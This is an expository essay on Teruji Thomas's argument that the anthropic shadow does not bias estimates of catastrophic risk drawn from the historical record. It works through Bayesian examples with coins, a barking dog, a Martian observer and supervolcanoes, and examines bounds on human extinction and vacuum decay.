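# Teruji Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow in catastrophe-risk estimates

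## The claim that survivors underestimate catastrophes

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left no one to discover them. If an asteroid had sterilised the Earth a million years ago, no one would be here to find the crater. Several writers on catastrophic risk have argued that, because of this, anyone who estimates the chance of a deadly event by counting past ones will get too low a number. The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts that some possible histories are unobservable, but holds that this is "essentially irrelevant" to estimating risks. On this view, what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could hardly have had different evidence.

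Thomas mainly argues against *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom 2010). The reply also applies to *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005), which estimates how often cosmic disasters destroy habitable planets, and to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall 2019), which gives an upper bound on the natural risk of human extinction.

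Both sides reason with Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it reads:

Pr(H | E) = Pr(H) × Pr(E | H) / Pr(E)

Pr(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and Pr(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. Pr(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Since Pr(E) is the same for every hypothesis, evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses with higher likelihood. Suppose it rains on one night in five, and the street is wet on nine mornings in ten after rain and one in ten otherwise. The probability of rain and a wet street is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of no rain and a wet street is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Someone who sees a wet street should therefore give rain a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

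An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because evidence reaches people only under certain conditions. A pollster who asks people by telephone whether they own one will find that they all do. For catastrophes, the condition is that the observer exists. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example that if humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact, every human geologist would find such a stretch in the past, whatever the true rate of impacts.

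### The single-event model

Ćirković and colleagues turn this thought into a formula. They take one stretch of the past and one kind of disaster, which either happened in that stretch or did not. P is the chance that the disaster happens, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it if it does. The evidence is simply that people exist today. Without a disaster, the model treats that evidence as certain, so its likelihood is 1. With a disaster, its likelihood is Q. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that the disaster happened, given that people are here:

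Pr(disaster | people exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The denominator adds up the two ways of arriving at a world with people in it: no disaster (1 − P), or a disaster that they survived (PQ). Whenever survival is uncertain, the answer comes out lower than P. Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this posterior and name the result the "overconfidence parameter", η:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

"Anthropic Shadow" gives the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, the supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. It assumes that the probability of one such eruption per million years of human evolution is P = 0.5, and that the probability of humans surviving it is Q = 0.1. The posterior probability of an eruption, given survival, is then 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, or about 9%. Dividing P by this posterior gives η = 5.5.

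Among 200 hypothetical Earths, the volcano erupts on 100, and people survive on 10 of those. The other 100 have no eruption, so 110 planets have people. Only 10 of those 110, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past, although the volcano erupted on half of the 200 planets.

Ćirković and colleagues conclude from this that the true chance of such an eruption is 5.5 times what people would first estimate. Their arithmetic is correct, but Thomas objects that 5.5 measures how few eruptions survivors should expect when they already know the chance, and that it should not be used to raise a chance inferred from the record.

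The formula can also be written as η = P + (1 − P)/Q, which makes its behaviour easier to see. With P held at 0.5, deadlier events give these values:

| Chance of survival, Q | Probability that the disaster happened, given that people exist | η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 500.5 |

The underestimate is also worse for rarer events. With Q at 0.1, η rises from 5.5 towards 10 as P falls towards zero. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. If a disaster is certain to kill everyone, survivors will find no past cases of it, whether its chance was one in a billion or nine in ten. Ćirković and colleagues infer that estimates of the risk of such disasters deserve "no confidence" if they are drawn from the historical record. They grant that this may seem obvious, but think that few risk analysts have taken it in.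 This inference is the paper's boldest claim and the one Thomas most directly contradicts.

A longer version of the model covers N occasions on which disaster might strike. Now α is the chance of a disaster on each occasion, and β is the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is:

(N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

Observers who find no disasters learn nothing about how lethal disasters are, because the last factor is then 1 for any β. Observers who find many can infer that disasters are seldom lethal. Ćirković and colleagues expected computer simulations of many such worlds to show strong bias among the survivors, and left the results to a later study. The formula gives their view less clear support. Once k is fixed, α appears only in the part that would give the probability of k heads in N coin tosses, and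 the survival factor is the same for every value of α. This is close to Thomas's main point.

### Craters, volcanoes and colliders

In practice, P has to be estimated. Geologists count craters, volcanic basins and layers of ash, and build a distribution of past events from them. Ćirković and colleagues contrast this with the actual distribution in nature, such as that of asteroids and comets on paths that cross the Earth's, and hold that only the actual distribution can support predictions. Erosion makes the two distributions differ by removing old traces. According to Ćirković and colleagues, the anthropic shadow adds a further bias that remains after geologists have corrected for erosion.

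Proponents of the anthropic shadow illustrate it with a chart of past disasters, with time along one axis and severity along the other. An ancient disaster could have been severe and still left time for life to recover, which takes tens of millions of years after a mass extinction. A recent disaster of the same severity would have prevented today's observers from existing. So the shadow is the corner of the chart for recent, very severe disasters, which must be empty.

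To illustrate this, they plot the size of known impact craters against their age, using the Earth Impact Database as it stood in 2010. Large young craters are missing, with one clear outlier, the Chicxulub crater, which is about 65 million years old and comes from the impact that scientists link to the extinction of the dinosaurs. They point out that nobody could ever find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, so the lack of such traces does not show that these asteroids pose a vanishingly small threat.

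The plot is weak evidence for a bias, though. Ćirković and colleagues concede that many of the ages are poorly known, and they offer it only as a "possible illustration". The rarity of giant impacts would also leave that corner empty. If they come hundreds of millions of years apart, the last few tens of millions of years will usually contain none, whether or not anyone's existence depends on their absence.

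Not every hazard lies in the shadow. Ćirković and colleagues set three conditions: the hazard could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, it is sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of its frequency rest largely on records found on Earth. They list four kinds that qualify:

- impacts by asteroids and comets
- supervolcanic eruptions
- supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are explosions of stars and similarly violent flashes of radiation
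- extremely strong solar flares

The condition about Earth's records matters because evidence from elsewhere need not depend on anyone here having survived. Astronomers can watch supernovae in other galaxies. They also know enough about the stars near the Sun to judge the risk of a collision with a black hole without using Earth's past record, so Ćirković and colleagues expect little bias in that estimate. For impacts, they acknowledge that telescope searches are now more important evidence than craters. The Moon preserves its craters far better than Earth does, but researchers in 2010 could not precisely date a large set of them, and most of the big ones date from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. Ćirković and colleagues' best example of a catastrophe that starts on Earth is a supervolcano.

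Their sharpest application is to particle colliders. Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, considered the possibility that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into the lower state, and the change would spread at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Hut and Rees judged the danger from accelerators negligible because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already collide at much higher energies. As Ćirković and colleagues present the argument, the Earth and the Moon have survived some 4.5 billion years of this bombardment, so adding a little more is safe.

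Ćirković and colleagues reply that this reassurance is worthless as it stands. They argue that Q = 0 for vacuum collapse, since anyone who asks about its probability must live somewhere it has not reached. Estimates based on the Earth's survival are therefore "completely unreliable". They criticize the 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider for the same reason, since it also appealed to the age of the solar system.

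In their abstract, Hut and Rees appeal not just to the Earth and the Moon but to our whole past light cone, meaning every place and time from which light could have reached us by now. That region had survived about 100,000 collisions at energies of 10¹¹ GeV and above. In *Vacuum Stability*, a later account of the argument, Hut puts laboratory collisions at barely more than 10³ GeV. But if the objection works against the Earth's survival, it also works against the light cone's, because a collapse almost anywhere in that region would have reached us already. We could not have observed one there, just as we could not have observed one on Earth.

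Ćirković and colleagues nevertheless do not call colliders dangerous. They accept Hut and Rees's separate point that any conceivable accelerator produces far fewer risky collisions than nature does. They also cite with approval Tegmark and Bostrom's finding, from a different argument based on how late the Earth formed, that such a collapse happens less than once in a billion years.

### How the idea spread

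Colliders also prompted Tegmark and Bostrom's warning in 2005. Physicists had examined whether a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might cause a catastrophe, and were reassured by the natural collisions that the world had already survived. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that long survival gives "a false sense of security", since observers by definition live in places lucky enough to have escaped destruction. They wrote that survival alone does not seem to rule out the possibility that vacuum decay sterilises a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years and that our planet has just been extremely lucky.

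*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) set out the mathematics, including P, Q, η and the figure of 5.5, three years before the joint paper. Ćirković used it for a different purpose, to undercut an argument that complex life must be rare in the galaxy because the Earth's catastrophes were finely tuned, frequent enough to drive evolution and mild enough not to end it. If selection skews the Earth's record, nobody can tell from that record alone whether the Earth's history is unusual. Ćirković also explained the bias without algebra, noting that people can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented them from being here to look.

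Later writers linked the effect to survivorship bias, the mistake of treating those who came through an ordeal as typical of everyone who faced it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wrote of possible "survivorship bias", but judged that it was unlikely to affect their own bounds much. Thomas notes that one of the three, Toby Ord, described the anthropic shadow as a source of survivorship bias in the book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord still treats survival as evidence about risk. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the book, he reasons from humanity's 2,000 centuries of existence to a natural extinction risk below about one in 2,000 per century, while admitting that some theories of anthropic reasoning would pose problems for the argument.

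The same interview gives a thought experiment that makes the anthropic shadow persuasive. In it, thousands of planets are inhabited, and a recurring disaster wipes out 99% of them each time it strikes. People on the few remaining planets see no such disaster in their past and conclude that the risk is low. They would conclude this however high the risk was, so their confidence seems to be no evidence that it is low.

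Thomas gives two similar examples from ordinary sampling. A woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only fish longer than six inches, so her catch tells her little or nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. A man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is not evidence for the diet, because the same would be true of any centenarians he picked. A fatal eruption in our own past seems similar to the small fish, because nobody could have observed one. It is therefore natural to think that nobody learns anything from its absence.

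## Thomas's argument from a coin, a dog and a Martian

Thomas thinks that both examples mislead, because changing one detail in each reverses the verdict. Suppose the woman knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. She still cannot catch a small fish, but the six-inch holes are now evidence that the pond has none, since the designer would otherwise have made the holes smaller. Or suppose that the man picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten reached 100. As before, no centenarian can have had a fatal heart attack, but the survival of all ten to that age is now good evidence for the diet.

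The woman knows that her net has big holes and that she has caught only big fish. Given the holes, the catch is no further evidence about small fish in either version, though it would be evidence against them if she had no idea how big the holes were. The versions differ in whether the holes themselves are evidence about the pond. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* has a similar example, but contrasts the coarse net with one that samples all the fish at random. Thomas's contrast is sharper, because in both versions the woman has the same net and the same catch, and could not have caught a small fish.

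This supports Thomas's guiding premise that people should reason from the evidence they have, not the evidence they could have had. Philosophers have debated a similar point about a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed the alternative, yet survival seems to be good evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. But if the prisoner treats being alive as background information, survival is certain on every hypothesis and favours none of them. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) argues that the philosopher Elliott Sober sees selection effects in everyday cases only because he is confused about what to treat as background. Kotzen writes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers agree people should use all their evidence, which often includes how they got it, but disagree about how to apply this rule.

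### Jack and the supervolcano

Thomas's main case, Supervolcano, extends the single-event model to a long series of possible eruptions. Earth has one person in each generation until life dies out. Before each generation, including the first, an eruption has a chance P of happening, and life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack is the nth Earthling, where n is large. He knows Q but not P. From the geological record he learns f, the frequency of eruptions so far, and he knows that none was fatal.

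Thomas claims that Jack should become confident that P is close to f if n is large enough. If eruptions came before 4% of a very long series of generations, Jack should put P at about 4%. This holds no matter how deadly he knows eruptions to be, even if his ancestors must have been extremely lucky to survive.

On this view, Jack is in the same position as someone who estimates a coin's bias by flipping it. Two differences might seem to matter. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and Jack would not exist if one had happened. Thomas puts two cases between the coin and the volcano, so that each step changes one thing.

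### The coin and the dog

In Ordinary Coin, Jacob is bored at home and wants to know the chance P that his favourite coin lands heads. He flips it n times and gets heads with frequency f. If the chance of heads is p, the probability of this result is:

Pr(F = f | P = p) = [n! / ((fn)! × (n − fn)!)] × p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn)

Here fn is the number of heads. The part in square brackets counts the possible orders of heads and tails, and the rest is the probability of any one order. As p varies, the likelihood peaks at p = f, and the peak narrows as n grows. Suppose 40% of the flips land heads. After 20 flips, the result is about 67% as likely if P = 0.5 as it is if P = 0.4. This falls to 30% after 60 flips and 0.03% after 400. With enough flips, Jacob should become confident that P is close to 0.4.

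In Barking Dog, Jacob also has a dog, Gemma, who gets excited by portraits. Whenever the coin lands heads, she barks with probability 1 − q, which Jacob knows. She happens never to bark. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents a fatal one. Mathematically, the case differs from Ordinary Coin in that Jacob has an extra piece of evidence, Gemma's silence, whose probability depends on the number of heads.

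It makes no difference to his estimate. Given fn heads, the probability that Gemma stays silent is q^(fn), and p does not appear in it. Suppose that Jacob gets two heads in 20 flips, and that q is 0.1:

| Probability of | if P = 0.1 | if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| two heads in 20 flips | 28.5% | 0.018% |
| silence, given two heads | 1% | 1% |
| both | 0.285% | 0.00018% |

Two heads are nearly 1,600 times as likely if the chance of heads is 0.1 as they are if it is 0.5. Including the silence divides both likelihoods by 100, so their ratio stays the same. If Jacob had not counted the heads, the silence would have been evidence that there were few of them. Since he has the count, the silence gives him no further evidence about P.

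### The Martian

In The Martians, a parallel series of generations lives on Mars, with no risk of extinction. Jill is the nth Martian and Jack's contemporary. She studies the Earth and learns that eruptions have occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal. Her evidence has the same structure as Jacob's, except that eruptions affect how many people ever exist, whereas Gemma's barking presumably does not.

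Thomas notes that Ćirković and colleagues sometimes write as if this were the crucial feature. But Jacob's calculation used no premise about the number of people, and it would be odd if everyday reasoning about coins depended on one. If Jill too should match her probabilities to the known chances, which is disputed, then she can reason as Jacob does and should become confident that P is close to f.

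The last step, from Jill back to Jack, isolates the anthropic shadow itself. Jill could have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past and Jack could not. If that matters, the two of them should reach different estimates. Thomas argues that they should not, because we can fill in the story so that they share nearly all their evidence:

- Both know how the chances work on Earth, and both know Q, but neither knows P.
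- Both know the history of the universe so far, including the frequency of eruptions. They know that Jack and Jill exist, and that these two are the nth Earthling and the nth Martian.
- Each of them knows "I exist" and "I am Jack or Jill".

Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill", and this is the main knowledge they cannot share. These are self-locating beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to how the world is in itself.

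"I am Jack" is evidence about P only if it is more probable on some values of P than on others. The shared evidence already includes the existence of both Jack and Jill, so whatever P is, the only possibilities left are that I am Jack and that I am Jill. If these are equally likely, "I am Jack" has a probability of one half on every value of P, and learning it cannot change the estimate. Jack's existence is evidence about P because it depended on the Earth's luck, but Jill has that evidence too, since she knows that Jack exists.

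*Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* defends the broader view that purely self-locating information is never evidence about anything else. Thomas does not need a claim that broad. Learning who one is can matter when the hypotheses imply different numbers of people one might be, but here they imply the same number, two.

### Does Jack know something special?

One might object that Jack, unlike Jill, can know a priori (without looking at the world) that no eruption was fatal, because he exists. Thomas replies that Jack infers this from the set-up and the fact that there is an nth Earthling. Jack also had to learn that he is that Earthling. For all he could know a priori, he might have been Jill, living on Mars.

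Thomas adds that it is unclear why a priori knowledge would matter anyway. This seems too quick, because if Jack were certain from the start that no eruption had been fatal, whatever the value of P, he could not count that fact as evidence for a low P. He would be like a prisoner who treats being alive as background knowledge. The argument therefore depends on Thomas's first answer, that Jack learns of the Earth's survival in the same sense as Jill does.

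In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Will Howard proposed a game that tests the comparison. A player draws balls from a jar, puts each one back, and dies on drawing a red one. After an unknown number of rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Jack plays for real throughout, while Jill's early rounds are only practice. Suppose that 20% of the balls are red. Jill will probably notice and take the fixed risk. If Jack reaches the choice, he has seen no red balls, so after many rounds he will conclude that they are rare and draw again. Howard argued that Jack should therefore distrust his record.

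Howard later withdrew the objection, after writing a simulation in which ordinary Bayesian updating gave Jack the best strategy too. An example with 1,000 Jacks shows why. Half have jars that are 20% red, and half have jars that are 1% red. After 20 rounds, about 6 of the first group and 409 of the second are still alive. The 6 will indeed be misled, but a survivor who cannot see into the jar should think it very likely that he is one of the 409. The average risk of another draw among all the survivors is about 1.3%, well below 10%.

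### Elga, Weatherson and equal probabilities

In his argument, Thomas treats "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" as equally likely. A subjective Bayesian, who thinks rational people are fairly free to choose their priors, may say Jack is allowed to weight them differently.

The best-known argument for equal weights comes from Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil learns that a duplicate of him exists, with the same experiences and apparent memories, and that the duplicate will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be himself or the duplicate, and so should surrender. The general principle is that if two people in the same possible world are in subjectively indistinguishable situations, anyone who might be either should think they are equally likely to be one or the other.

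Elga supports this with a case in which researchers duplicate a sleeper called Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads. In another version, they let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still give heads a probability of 10%, because he has learned nothing relevant to the toss. Together with less controversial premises, this implies that when both wake, each should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

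Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot a particular probability, but Al has no such reason to give an exact probability to being Al. He could treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. When he wakes alone, he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so he becomes uncertain about the coin in the same way. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, make the related objection that Elga's reasoning is circular, because one step is justified only if the principle is already true.

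Elga's principle does not quite fit Jack and Jill in any case, since life on Earth and life on Mars need not feel the same. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Thomas instead derives equal weights from a rule about when people should match their probabilities to known chances. The rule implies that purely self-locating hypotheses such as "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" deserve equal probability. Thomas says that Weatherson's worries about symmetry do not directly apply to this kind of argument, because it does not appeal to symmetry. But it assumes that known chances still apply after someone learns a fact that links a coin toss to who they are or what time it is. Weatherson rejects that assumption in Al's case, so the argument may not persuade him.

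The dispute matters less for Jack than for Dr. Evil. Jack only needs the probability of "I am Jack" to be the same for every value of P, whether it is one half or 0.3. It could also be a range, if each probability in the range stayed fixed as P varied.

Even if the probability of "I am Jack" did vary with P, a long record would usually outweigh it. Suppose that Jack finds "I am Jack" ten times as probable if P is 0.5 as if P is 0.4. If eruptions came before 160 of 400 generations, the record favours 0.4 by a factor of more than 3,000, so the combined evidence still favours 0.4 by more than 300 to one. For the anthropic shadow to persist, the weight of "I am Jack" would have to keep growing as the generations passed. Thomas also points out that the subjective Bayesian's objection applies no more to Jack than to Jill, so if Jill must end up confident that P is near f, Jack must too.

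### When every eruption is fatal

The hardest case for Thomas is Q = 0, where no one survives an eruption. Ćirković and colleagues say that the historical record deserves no confidence in this case. Once Jack knows that he is the nth Earthling, he can tell that there have been no eruptions without examining any rocks, so it may seem that he can learn nothing from the record.

Like the woman with the net, Jack has two pieces of evidence: he is the nth Earthling, and there were no fatal eruptions in the first n generations. The second adds nothing once the first is known, but the first is strong evidence about P, because the probability that the Earth reaches an nth generation is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000, that is about 37% if the chance of an eruption is one in 1,000, and about 0.004% if it is one in 100. The existence of a thousandth Earthling therefore favours the lower chance by a factor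 of about 8,500.

So Jack resembles the woman whose net someone made to suit the pond, not the woman in the original example. His being the nth Earthling bears on P in the way that the size of the holes in her net bears on the fish. Thomas concedes that neither version of the centenarian example exactly matches Jack's situation. He relies instead on the comparison with the coin to settle which analogy to trust.

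Thomas compares Q = 0 to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Anyone who saw this would become confident that the chance of heads is close to zero, but they should not conclude that it is zero. A chance cannot be below zero, so an observed frequency of zero is probably an underestimate. Someone who first treated every possible chance of heads as equally likely would now give heads a probability of one in 1,002 on the next flip. Jack should reason the same way about an eruption if he began with the same prior about P. In the online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter, Trammell, made the same point about a place where it has never rained. The recorded frequency there is an underestimate of the chance of rain, and the right response is to start with a prior and lower the estimate as the dry spell lengthens.

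The result holds only when n is large, and the same is true for coins. If Jack were only the third Earthling, he could learn little from a record without eruptions, since even a 30% chance of a fatal eruption before each generation would leave a 34% chance of getting that far. The result also requires an open-minded prior. If Jack has ruled out every value of P near f before he looks, no record can lead him to accept one. If his prior is merely very lopsided, he will need a longer record to bring his estimate close to f.

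## Why the 5.5-fold correction fails, and two other estimates

If Jack can treat his record like a run of coin flips, he should not multiply the frequency he finds by 5.5. Thomas attributes that correction to a form of base-rate neglect, which means judging by one piece of evidence while ignoring what was probable beforehand.

Thomas's example of this mistake is a medical test. Suppose the test is negative for 1% of people with a disease and for everyone without it. A negative result is then strong evidence that Jones is healthy, but Jones is still about 91% likely to be ill if 99.9% of people like Jones have the disease. Among 100,000 such people, 999 ill people and 100 healthy people would test negative.

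### Two effects that cancel

Thomas makes three claims about events that might end life on Earth:

- The long survival of life is evidence that P is low.
- For someone who already knows that life has survived, the recorded frequency is evidence that P is higher than that frequency.
- These two effects cancel out, so the record as a whole is evidence that P is close to the recorded frequency.

Thomas finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to decipher, but thinks they consider the upward effect and neglect the downward one.

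To see the upward effect, imagine Jack when he knows that no eruption was fatal but has not yet counted the eruptions. If he learned that the chance of an eruption was p, he should expect to find fewer than p would suggest, because every extra eruption was another chance for life to end. The chance that a generation without a fatal eruption had a survivable one is the posterior from the single-event model:

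p0 = pq / (1 − p + pq)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 it comes to 1/11, which is 5.5 times lower than p.

Solving the equation for p gives the chance that would lead survivors to expect a given frequency f:

f0 = f / (q + (1 − q)f)

If f is 1/11 and q is 0.1, f0 is 1/2. So if Jack finds one eruption in every 11 generations, that is evidence that P is near 1/2, and the evidence gets stronger as the record gets longer. But his conclusion should also depend on what he believed before he counted the eruptions. By then, the Earth's survival had already given him strong evidence that P was near zero.

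Take a record of 11 generations with one eruption, which was not fatal, and compare two values of P:

| Probability of | if P = 1/11 | if P = 1/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fatal eruption in 11 generations | 39.1% | 0.139% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| one eruption, given that none was fatal | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| both | 3.86% | 0.054% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Getting one head in 11 coin flips also favours a heads probability of 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1. Only someone who ignores the top row will prefer 1/2. A longer record widens the gap. With two eruptions in 22 generations, the count favours 1/2 by 15 to 1, but survival favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1.

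### Why survivors are biased on average

Counting planets shows why it is consistent for Jack to expect fewer eruptions than P would normally produce if he knows P, yet to believe that P is near f if he knows f. Suppose that the chance of an eruption in each generation is 1/11 on 100,000 planets and 1/2 on another 100,000. After 11 generations, life survives on about 39,100 of the safer planets and 139 of the more dangerous ones. Those 139 planets have had an average of one eruption each, instead of the five or six that a chance of 1/2 would normally produce, which is the 5.5-fold shortfall.

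However, a survivor who finds one eruption in the record does not know which kind of planet she is on. About 3,855 of the safer planets and 54 of the dangerous ones have survivors and exactly one past eruption, so she should be nearly 99% confident that she lives on a safer planet.

Ćirković and colleagues are right that the frequencies survivors find are statistically biased, since they average less than P for any fixed P between 0 and 1. But multiplying by 5.5 would be the right correction only if survivors were as common on dangerous planets as on safe ones.

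Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached the same result two years before Thomas by imagining a planet where disasters kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. On average, people who still see a blue sky underestimate the rate of disasters. But once they have counted the disasters in their record, the colour of the sky gives them no further evidence about the rate.

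One reader objected that the comparison fails if people cannot live under a green sky, because they should then treat the blue sky as certain and not count it as evidence. The reader later withdrew this argument. Crisford tests the idea with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at his own head, pulls the trigger and survives. If his survival were not evidence about which gun he had picked, he would have no reason to keep the same gun for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times.

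### The multi-event model

The cancellation also follows from Ćirković and colleagues' own longer model, in which α is the chance of a disaster on each of N occasions and β is the chance that a disaster is lethal, because the model's survival factor does not contain α. They assume a uniform prior, which treats every combination of α and β as equally likely. If the record holds k disasters, the posterior for α is then the same as for the chance of heads on a coin that lands heads k times in N flips, with an average of (k + 1)/(N + 2). In the case they plot, with two disasters on four occasions, the most probable value of α is 1/2, which is the recorded frequency and needs no adjustment for survival.

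Their printed formula for the posterior appears to have its constant inverted. It multiplies by 1/((1 + k)(1 + N)) but should multiply by (1 + k)(1 + N), which is 15 in the plotted case. The error rescales the whole distribution but does not change which values are most probable.

The bias that Ćirković and colleagues expected among simulated survivors would be towards safety. The chance that observers survive all N occasions is (1 − αβ)^N, which is highest where disasters never happen or never kill. A plot in the 2010 paper shows this decline in observers as the dangers rise. The 5.5-fold correction leaves out this downward effect.

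Selection does change which records are common. Under the uniform prior, every count of disasters from 0 to N is equally frequent among all worlds, but observers survive in a world with k disasters with probability only 1/(k + 1). Records with no disasters are therefore more common among survivors than among all worlds. Survivors with such a record should estimate the chance of disaster as 1/(N + 2), just as they would estimate the chance of heads for a coin that had never landed heads in N tosses.

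### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the annual rate μ at which natural causes would drive humanity extinct. If the rate is constant, the probability that humanity lasts at least t years is e^(−μt). They take humanity to be at least 200,000 years old, so the likelihood of each rate is:

L(μ) = e^(−200,000μ)

The probability that humanity would have survived to the present is about 0.998 if the extinction rate is 10⁻⁸ per year, or one extinction in 100 million years. It is less than one in a million if the rate is 7 × 10⁻⁵, or one in about 14,000 years. Humanity's survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the true rate is below 7 × 10⁻⁵.

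Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then consider whether selection has biased this estimate. Early humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, nobody could have studied a short human past, and a long one might only show that our ancestors were lucky. They add that the bias doesn't depend on consciousness, since a machine would need the same correction if its ability to estimate the rate was correlated with the rate.

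To make the correction, they let T be humanity's total lifespan and S the time that humans take to become observers, meaning able to study their own past. They then treat it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers:

L*(μ) = Pr(T ≥ 200,000 | T ≥ S, μ)

The result depends on S. If humans always need exactly 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years count as evidence, and the lower rate's advantage shrinks to two to one, from about a million to one. If they need exactly 200,000 years, the advantage disappears.

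If humans can become observers by chance at any time, the correction hardly matters. Even when that chance is tiny each year, the strictest bound rises only from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is because, when extinction rates are high, the few species that produce observers do so quickly, so those observers see a short past rather than one of 200,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. Some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

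Thomas argues that selection has not biased the estimate at all, even if the time is fixed. L* treats T ≥ S as background, but the fact that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers is itself evidence for a low rate. People also know that observers have already appeared, which is more specific than T ≥ S. The likelihood that takes in everything they know is:

L**(μ) = Pr(T ≥ 200,000 ≥ S | μ) = F(200,000) × e^(−200,000μ)

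Here F(200,000) is the probability that humans become observers within 200,000 years if they survive that long. If F(200,000) does not depend on μ, it multiplies every likelihood by the same amount, so L** supports the same rates as L. Suppose again that humans need exactly 190,000 years to become observers. Their survival to that point favours the lower rate by about 600,000 to one, and their survival through the next 10,000 years favours it by two to one. Multiplying these ratios gives the original advantage.

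If Thomas is right, the original bounds need no argument against fixed times. They still apply only to natural risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could reach a higher estimate.

### Vacuum decay and the date of the Earth

While Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try to correct the evidence from survival, Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival. Other planets provide some. Astronomers know that none from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, because they would still notice its gravitational pull. But vacuum decay spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached them too.

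For vacuum decay they therefore use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time before such a catastrophe strikes a given region. If τ were short, few regions would last long enough for planets to form late, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if τ were one billion years, a region would be about 20 times as likely to last 6.1 billion years as 9.1 billion.

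Tegmark and Bostrom combine this effect with an estimate of when habitable planets form. They find that if τ were below 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. The chance falls below 1% for τ under 1.6 billion years, and below 0.1% for τ under 1.1 billion. The result doesn't depend on how long observers take to evolve on a planet.

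Thomas objects that this method, too, treats the existence of observers as background and considers only what the Earth's late formation adds. People also know that no decay has reached this region in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. (The working paper mislabels this figure as the age of the Earth.) If τ does not affect how long planets take to form and observers take to evolve, the likelihood of all this evidence is proportional to e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. That exponential is below 5% when τ is under about 4.5 billion years. Ordinary reasoning from survival therefore sets a tighter limit than the method Tegmark and Bostrom devised to avoid such reasoning.

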